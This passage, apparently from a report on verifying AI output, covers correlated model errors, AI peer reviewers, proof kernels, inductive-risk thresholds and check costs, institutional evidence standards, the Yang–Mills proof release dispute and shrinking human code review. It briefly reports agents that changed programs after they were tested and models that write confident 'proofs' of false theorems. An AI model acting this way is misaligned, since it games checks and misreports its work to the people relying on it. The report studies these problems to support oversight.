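| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagree about many of the sentences. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that when 37 models all answered a question incorrectly, some of the agreement was due to flaws in the test. But flawed answer keys would have to be very common to explain correlations this large. Hossain and colleagues found that their correlations barely changed when they randomly reversed up to 10% of the right answers.

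A panel may still be more accurate than its best member, as the *SynthAVE* panel of 21 judges was. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

Mixing very different models makes a panel's judgments more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones whose errors had little in common with those of the leading models. The 11 models were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for a majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Users therefore have to test the whole panel on cases with known answers to find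 out how good it is.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

AI reviewers have found errors that people missed. Bianchi and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on papers that had already passed peer review at leading AI venues. They examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83%). One paper had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the researchers judged 86 potentially serious. These figures come from 60 papers in which the checker had already reported something serious, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

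Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from these reviews. Of the issues that the AI reviewers raised, 26% appeared in no human review. GPT-5.2 also scored higher than each paper's best human reviewer on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported (60.0% against 48.2%). But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, and their reviews were more alike. Two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Replacing three people with three AI systems would therefore probably narrow the range of problems that reviewers notice.

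The same checkers also missed many errors. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in their own papers, their checker found 60% of them. In Litvak's experiment, the best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. If the 11 systems Litvak lists had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have found all 100.

Combining Litvak's systems helped much more than combining the models that voted on Colombian law, because Litvak counted an error as found if any one system reported it. This works for papers because a person can often confirm an error once someone has pointed it out. Checking the reports takes time, though. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't measure how many were right.

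A report that finds no errors is less useful than a specific objection, because it gives the reader nothing specific to confirm. Suppose half of all papers contain one serious error, and a checker finds 60% of these errors and never raises a false alarm. A paper it clears still has a 29% chance of containing a serious error.

### When the AI only runs a checker

Sutherland used Claude Code to run proof checkers on Alpöge's proof, but his results don't depend on Claude's opinion of the mathematics, because the kernels did the checking. Readers need to know only that Claude Code ran the right program on the right file and reported the result accurately.

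This is much safer than asking a model whether a proof looks correct. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a test in which researchers gave models false theorems to prove. Even the best model returned a confident "proof" about 29% of the time. The paper concludes that verification has to come from a check that the system writing the proof can't pass just by getting agreement, such as a kernel.

Many smaller checks work the same way. Ordinary software can check whether a cited paper exists and whether a quoted sentence appears in it. A model or a person still has to judge whether the sentence supports the claim. In the finite-element study, comparing the submitted file with the tested one in software could have prevented the 15 cases in which an agent changed its program after testing it.

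An AI system asked to verify the dose program could read the program's forty lines and report that they look right. It could also write a short script that compares the program's output with the dosing table at every whole-gram weight from 500 g to 100 kg. The hospital can keep that script, have a programmer read it, and rerun it whenever the program or the table changes.

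## How much checking is enough, and who decides

Hospital pharmacists don't have time to check every output of every AI system. How much they should check depends partly on how much harm a missed error would do.

### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument about science in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

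The argument also works as arithmetic. Suppose an output has a probability p of being correct, using it when it is wrong costs A, and rejecting it when it is right costs R. Using it is better on average when (1 − p)A is less than pR, which means

p > A / (A + R)

If a wrong dose is 999 times as bad as making a pharmacist recalculate a correct one, the hospital should use a dose unchecked only if it is more than 99.9% likely to be right. If a wrong appointment letter is four times as bad as retyping a correct one, the threshold is 80%.

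Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, so no single threshold for accepting it would suit all of them. Under Jeffrey's approach, a mole classifier would report a 3% chance of cancer, and the doctor would decide whether to remove the mole. If the classifier reports only "benign", its developers have already chosen a threshold, and a doctor who would have removed the mole at 3% doesn't learn that the risk was that high.

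Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability is 3%. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that being 3% confident of something doesn't require any further belief about that confidence.

Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in 2000, based on studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, and leaving them out makes it look safer. The pathologists can't leave this choice to whoever reads the probability, because the probability depends on their counts. Likewise, somebody had to decide how to label the borderline moles in the classifier's training data.

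A pathologist could report a probability for every slide, but researchers make too many small choices to report a probability for each. They also have to decide when to stop collecting evidence, which nobody else can do for them afterwards. Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is still good for AI outputs, because one system may serve thousands of users with different things at stake.

### When a check pays for itself

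Suppose a check costs c and has a probability d of catching an error if there is one, and an uncaught error causes a loss L. The output is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the check is worth its cost when

(1 − p)dL > c

With p = 0.98 and d = 0.8, the check has a 1.6% chance of preventing the loss. The check is worth up to $16 if the loss would be $1,000, and up to $16,000 if the loss would be $1 million.

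People can use the same rule to decide when to stop checking. An output that passes the first check has about a 0.4% chance of being wrong, down from 2%. A second check is worth nothing if it misses the same errors as the first. If it is just as good as the first and makes independent mistakes, it is worth about $3 in the first case and $3,250 in the second.

The rule leaves out false rejections. If the check also rejects 5% of correct outputs, and sorting out each one costs 100 dollars, that adds an average of 4.90 dollars per output. The most the hospital should pay for the check then falls from 16 dollars to about 11.

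People also rarely know the error rate, p, well. If 1,000 cases have turned up no errors, p is probably below about 0.3%, but it could be anywhere in that range. With a million dollars at stake, the same check could therefore be worth anywhere from $0 to $2,400.

The rule's most serious omission is who bears the loss. Suppose an error would cost a million dollars, of which the software company would pay 1% and patients the rest. If the company considers only its own losses, it will spend at most $160 on a check that is worth $16,000 to the company and patients combined. Making the company liable for the whole loss would give it a reason to spend more, or a regulator could require the check.

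Averaging also makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million equivalent to a certain loss of $1,000. A large insurer can treat the two as equal, but nobody can compensate a baby who dies from an overdose, so a hospital may reasonably pay for more checking than the rule recommends.

### Who sets the standard

Institutions that judge claims for a living have had to settle these questions in advance. They differ in who decides and in which mistakes would be costly:

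| Institution | Who decides | If the standard is too low | If the standard is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay Mathematics Institute | Its directors, advised by mathematicians | A false proof wins $1 million | A deserving mathematician waits longer |
| FDA | Its own staff | A device harms patients | Patients go without a useful device |
| American courts | A judge | Bad evidence misleads a jury | A jury never sees good evidence |
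| Journals | Editors, advised by referees | Researchers build on a false result | A correct paper appears late or never |

### Mathematics prizes

Before awarding a prize, the Clay Institute waits until a solution has been published, at least two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. It doesn't check solutions that people send in. The process can take much longer than two years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of the prize problems, in 2002 and 2003, but the institute didn't award him the prize until 2010.

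Publication alone would be a poor test. *Latest on abc* (Woit, 2020) discusses a journal's decision to publish Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, and Peter Scholze and other experts still considered the proof flawed.

The institute can be far stricter than a nurse who has to give a dose tonight, because awarding a prize late does little harm, while taking one back would be embarrassing. Two years is still a long wait for a proof like Alpöge's, which several kernels accepted within about a day.

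### Medical devices

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk and generally asks for the most evidence about the riskiest. Under its regulations, a device counts as safe when valid scientific evidence shows that the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks, so the agency weighs the risks openly, as Rudner said people must.

Manufacturers bring most AI medical devices to the American market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to devices already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. This saves time and money, but the evidence for the new device then depends partly on how similar it really is to the old one.

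A device with no such predecessor has to meet a standard of its own. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites. They decided beforehand that it had to detect more than 85% of patients with the condition and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The higher target for detection suggests that they considered a missed case worse than an unnecessary referral. Doctors can also see from the targets that missing up to about one case in seven was considered acceptable, and take this into account.

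### Machine-generated evidence in court

Rule 702 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert witness to show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong.

In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York state case about a family trust, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his damages calculation but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The court asked Copilot the same question about the value of an investment on three computers and got three answers: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The answers differ by only about 0.3%, but the same calculation should give the same result every time. The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should hold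 a hearing on its reliability before admitting it.

Rule 702 leaves a possible gap, because a party might submit a machine's output without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to that output, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule still needs the approval of several judicial bodies and the Supreme Court, and Congress could block it, so it couldn't take effect before December 2027. Some critics worry that it would encourage lawyers to do without experts, which would leave nobody to cross-examine about how the machine works.

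After admitting evidence, a court still has to decide whether it proves the case. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which makes sense if mistakes in either direction are equally bad. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the formula for inductive risk gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. The same AI output could therefore be strong enough evidence to win a civil case but too weak for a criminal conviction.

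### Journals and authors' responsibility

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says journals should not list chatbots as authors because a chatbot can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy. Human authors must disclose how they used AI and are responsible for everything it contributed. They should also review AI output carefully, since it can sound authoritative and be wrong.

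Making authors responsible gives them a reason to check, because they bear some of the loss from an error. But it doesn't establish how much checking they should do.

Mathematicians traditionally expect more than a correct proof. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) consists of nine researchers who advise AI companies without pay and have no power over the companies' decisions. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes a long-standing norm that authors should understand a paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Authors who had a correct argument used to be able to explain it as well. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis didn't meet the norm when he released it, although machines had checked its steps more thoroughly than any referee could.

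### The Yang–Mills proof

Buzzard published his questions about Lean proofs before Alpöge's proof appeared, so nobody could accuse him of tailoring them to the result. OpenAI was still experimenting with how to release its results when it announced on 26 October 2026 that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory.

Physicists use this theory to describe electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its predictions agree with experiments extremely well, but mathematicians want proof that the equations define a consistent quantum theory. Such a proof is the "existence" part of another Millennium Prize problem. The other part is to prove a mass gap, meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI claimed only the existence part.

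According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the model produced a written proof on 9 September and the company finished a Lean version on 16 October. The company published neither with the announcement and left the release of the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) names them as Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and the Nobel laureate David Gross, who led the group.

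The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. It later added that OpenAI had approached it with an important claim it had neither expected nor asked for, and that it felt responsible for checking the claim first. This caution has some merit, since a wrong proof of that length could take up months of specialists' time. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that such groups also had to make sure earlier researchers received credit. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

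AGMAI called for immediate release. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a persistent critic of hype in physics, argued that OpenAI had already publicised a misleading claim, so secrecy protected no one and only prevented other experts from challenging it. He also pointed out that Jaffe was the only member who specialised in rigorous constructions of such theories.

The critics have the better argument. OpenAI could have waited for the committee to finish before announcing the result, or published the proof with the announcement. It had completed the Lean version ten days earlier, so outsiders could have started checking at once. For a computer science result announced the same day, OpenAI released the AI's output while outside experts worked on explaining it. Hundreds of readers would also probably catch more errors than five, and a mistake in this proof would have injured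 nobody.

On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee's members had checked that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem. They released about a million lines of Lean code but held back the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit reports that within hours other people were using AI agents to produce readable explanations from the code.

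The release started a dispute about what the theorem means. Mathematicians can approximate the theory on finite grids and then make the grids finer and larger. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of these approximations settles on a limit, but other sequences might settle on different ones. For example, the list 0, 1, 0, 1, … contains one sequence that settles on 0 and another that settles on 1. Woit quotes the official description of the prize problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, as excluding such existence proofs unless they also establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap. He says OpenAI's proof is of this kind. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the accompanying paper states that it does not prove that the limit is unique or that there is a mass gap.

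Jaffe was on the committee that approved the result, and Witten called it a "very important milestone", so neither seems to share Woit's low opinion of it. But the result could be a milestone and still not meet the prize's definition of existence, and the full prize also requires a mass gap. A reader of Woit's blog raised a related worry, that a complicated construction might describe particles that don't interact. The reader knew of no standard list of checks that would settle whether somebody had constructed Yang–Mills theory.

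By late November the committee had yielded to what it called "a good deal of controversy" and released the written proof with its assessments. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the assessments of pure Yang–Mills theory mainly confirm that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. He calls the assessments of the manuscript's other two theories, which include matter particles, highly incomplete. OpenAI had described one of these theories as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. Woit rejects that description, partly because the model has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model.

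### More output than people can review

The committee spent two weeks on one result before approving it. On 6 October OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release (2026) "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power".

Programmers have the same problem every day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go into the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

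Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
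|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People still reviewed more code in total than before. But if they reviewed 89% of pull requests in early 2025, then 11 of every 100 had no human review. The company now receives 310 pull requests for every 100 it received then, and about 99 of those 310 have no human review, nine times as many as before.

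He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly across the company and didn't rise among developers after they started using AI. But these measures miss errors that nobody has noticed, and people notice fewer errors when they read less of the code. The company also had newer software and larger AI budgets than many others, and developers chose when to start using the tools. In their main estimate, He and colleagues therefore attribute to AI an increase to about 1.5 times the earlier output, not the full doubling.

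Public projects also review AI-assisted code less than other code, though the size of the gap is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI system were closed without explicit review. Approval of these changes was especially quick for contributors with little responsibility for the existing code, who probably know it least well.

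He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. Otherwise the standard falls whenever reviewers get busy, without anyone choosing to lower it.

The rule for when a check is worth doing can help with that choice. Suppose a hospital pharmacist has four hours, enough to check either a program that calculates drug doses or four small scripts that print staff rotas. The dose program has a 2% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost a million dollars. Each script has a 20% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost 1,000 dollars. If the pharmacist would catch 80% of errors either way, checking the dose program would save 16,000 dollars on average, and checking the scripts would save 640. The pharmacist should check the dose program, even though each script is ten times as likely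 to be wrong.
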